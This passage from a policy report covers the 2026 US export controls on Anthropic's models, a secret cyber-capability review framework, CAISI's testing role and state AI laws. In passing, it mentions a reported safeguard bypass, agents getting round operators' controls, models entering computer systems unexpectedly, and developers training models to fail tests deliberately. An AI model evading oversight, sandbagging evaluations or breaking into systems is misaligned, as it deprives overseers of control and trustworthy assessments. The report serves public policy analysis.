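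The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies this as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to require a particular company to get a licence. Mayer Brown calls its use on AI models unprecedented. Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

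US export law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

#### The reported bypass

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government believed that the bypass gave Fable 5 abilities on the level of Mythos. Anthropic disagreed the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said it had seen the technique reveal only a few minor, known flaws, and argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no company could release a new frontier model.

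Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic was defending its own product, so its tests deserve some caution. But its claim is specific enough for others to check, whereas Lutnick's letter contained no evidence. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

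Anthropic compared Fable 5 with existing AI. Jackson and colleagues criticise this practice, but it suits a decision about a recall, because withdrawing Fable 5 does little to stop an attacker who can get the same help from GPT-5.5. The comparison would be a poor way to decide how much risk all these models together should be allowed to create.

#### The return of the models and its conditions

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations on 26 June. This order makes sense if the main concern is who uses a model, because the government knew who was on the list but could not know who would use Fable 5.

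On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests from programmers than before.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic's own list is longer and includes early government access to some future models and their safeguards, and computing power for government research.

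Anthropic has also begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which can score zero on CVSS. The draft has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. In June the government and Anthropic disagreed mainly about the first criterion, and a shared scale would have made that clear without settling the disagreement.

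### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites Axios reporting that the administration cleared a wide release on 8 July.

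The framework meant to govern such cases did not yet exist. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was finished but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the White House has kept the rest of the framework private even though it is not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of open-source models were largely left out, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right has called for the framework to be published.

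The White House had still not released the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether participating developers may share their models with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters to Britain because AISI tests American models before release only with their developers' permission.

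### What CAISI does

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreements with NIST, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI staff and experts from other agencies can also test models in classified settings.

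CAISI therefore has much of the experience the new review needs, but the order gives it a minor role. The agencies in charge must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, when they design the review. The order does not name NIST among the bodies the NSA director is to consult about the threshold.

According to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments days after the president signed the order. If so, the instruction had exceptions, because CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. An exception for foreign models would leave the public better informed about the hacking capabilities of Chinese models than of American ones.

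In October, the centre also issued voluntary guidance with the NSA and CISA on incidents during training and testing in which agents act without instruction and get round their operators' controls. The ten practices include confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. This advice addresses a mistake OpenAI made in July, when it restarted its tests too hastily. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

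### Whether the benchmark should be secret

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. They could reveal which attacks the NSA considers difficult or valuable, and perhaps how it carries out its own. A developer that knew the questions could also train a model to fail those tasks while leaving its hacking skills otherwise intact. Although testers usually worry about inflated scores, a developer might prefer a low score here because a model below the threshold avoids the review.

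Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that there may be less to hide than outsiders imagine. Nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and the practical purpose of the review is to give the government a head start on new abilities, for both attack and defence. On this view, publishing the framework would reassure the public less than critics expect.

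These arguments justify keeping test questions secret better than they justify keeping the procedure secret. AISI keeps many of its tasks private but publishes scores, time limits and the number of attempts. De Mooy points out that American export rules have long worked in a similar way. For decades the government kept its assessment methods classified, but the rules stated the strength of encryption or speed of computer that required a licence, so companies could tell whether they needed one.

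De Mooy proposes that the government publish which kinds of capability trigger a review, how long a review can last, and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. About 100 organisations already have early access, and outsiders don't know how they qualified. De Mooy also proposes that developers receive written reasons and be able to appeal to another authority, and that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it has reviewed and the results.

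The most debatable proposal is to let a model go on sale automatically when the review deadline passes. A fixed deadline might force testers to let a model through even if they found something alarming on the last day. De Mooy answers that the government could still hold the model back, but would have to name the law it was using and explain why. That requirement would have done little to slow the June order, but it would have greatly changed how Anthropic could respond.

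In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or one run by MITRE, as independent assessors. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

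These centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government. Liu would have the Defense Department appoint them, and the NSA belongs to that department. They would probably be good at spotting a badly designed test but less likely to resist political pressure.

#### Whether the review is really voluntary

Reddy observes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that, because the benchmark is secret, a developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. A developer that stays away also has no say in who gets early access. Companies could decline to take part, which would make the scheme irrelevant, but Reddy thinks the events of June make this unlikely.

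The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in all but name, as does *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. The order of events supports them. The government withdrew one company's model, a competitor then accepted a limited release at the government's request, and the first company promised to cooperate on future models as part of getting its own model back.

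The Center for American Progress goes further and calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the bar on licensing. This claim is legally doubtful, because the bar applies only to section 3 and Commerce acted under separate export laws, but it fairly describes the choice facing a developer.

Some critics also fear political favouritism. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic sued. No public evidence shows that this dispute influenced the export controls, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the controls may have been legitimate. But a secret standard makes it very hard for the government to prove that it treated Anthropic like any other company.

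Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems would hold sensitive details about the most capable models, which would make those systems an attractive target.

### What a test of hacking skill leaves out

Like other capability tests, the benchmark does not measure intent. This is reasonable for a first screen, because a developer can't know who will misuse a model it has not released. A more serious limitation is that the benchmark does not cover dangers other than cyberattacks.

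The American threshold measures only hacking, which is one of the four risks in the EU's code of practice. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it. A developer's most capable model is often its best at both, so the benchmark may select many of the models that need a biological review. But officials who spend their 30 days on cyber tests could miss the biological danger. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks more broadly, which reduces the problem if its findings reach the people in charge of the review.

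Skill is also different from recklessness, so a test that only measures whether a model can break into a network would not have shown that Mythos 5 was more reckless than its successors. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift in federal policy from safety, such as whether AI follows human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks.

The scheme may also miss some capable models. It would cover only American developers' top products, according to Politico reporting cited by Semafor, so Kimi K3 would be excluded. De Mooy adds that further training can make a model more dangerous after a review, and Mythos Preview did improve while keeping the same name.

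Finally, the benchmark can't take account of what a model will later control. The order leaves that danger to whoever installs the model.

### Rules with a public trigger

Other American rules also rest on judgements about cyber threats or serious harm from AI, but anyone can read what triggers them.

| Rule | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | A score on a classified cyber benchmark | Finished in August; still unpublished in mid-October |
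| Federal connected-vehicle rule | A supplier's links to China or Russia | Covers software from 2027 models and hardware from 2030 models |
| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for companies that earn over $500m a year | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar computing and revenue limits | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

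The Commerce Department bureau that restricted Fable 5 also wrote the connected-vehicle rule. The bureau feared that a foreign government could use a car's connections to spy on drivers or interfere with vehicles. It published a proposal in 2024, took comments from the industry and issued the final rule in January 2025. The rule bars certain communication systems and self-driving software from suppliers with links to China or Russia, and gives carmakers years to replace the hardware.

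Like the EU's restrictions on 5G suppliers, it concerns who controls a supplier, not how well the product resists attack, so a careless supplier from a friendly country can keep selling. Replacing a Chinese component with an American one would not necessarily remove the flaws that Wang and colleagues found in carmakers' cloud platforms.

California's law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The definition includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs the model at every step might not meet that description, although most recorded AI-assisted attacks have had a person in charge.

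California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. It counts the theft of model weights as an incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. The EU's code requires developers to report the theft itself, which is the better rule for threat assessment because officials would hear of a stolen model before someone used it. New York requires reports within 72 hours and is creating an office to oversee developers. Neither state's law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

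### What Congress may change

Congress has not yet given the federal review a basis in law. The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. De Mooy notes that the draft also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The FRONTIER Act was being rewritten at the start of December, and its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, may go ahead without her Republican co-author. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that the new version would require more incident reports and override only state laws weaker than its own. California and New York could keep any stricter rules. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will decide which to revive.

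The White House has added another voluntary scheme. On 29 September six companies signed an accord on controls and audits for frontier models, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the signatories, which include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By then they will also announce how they plan to introduce controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The planned controls address the behaviour behind the summer's break-ins, which the cyber benchmark does not measure, but the companies will choose and pay the auditors themselves.
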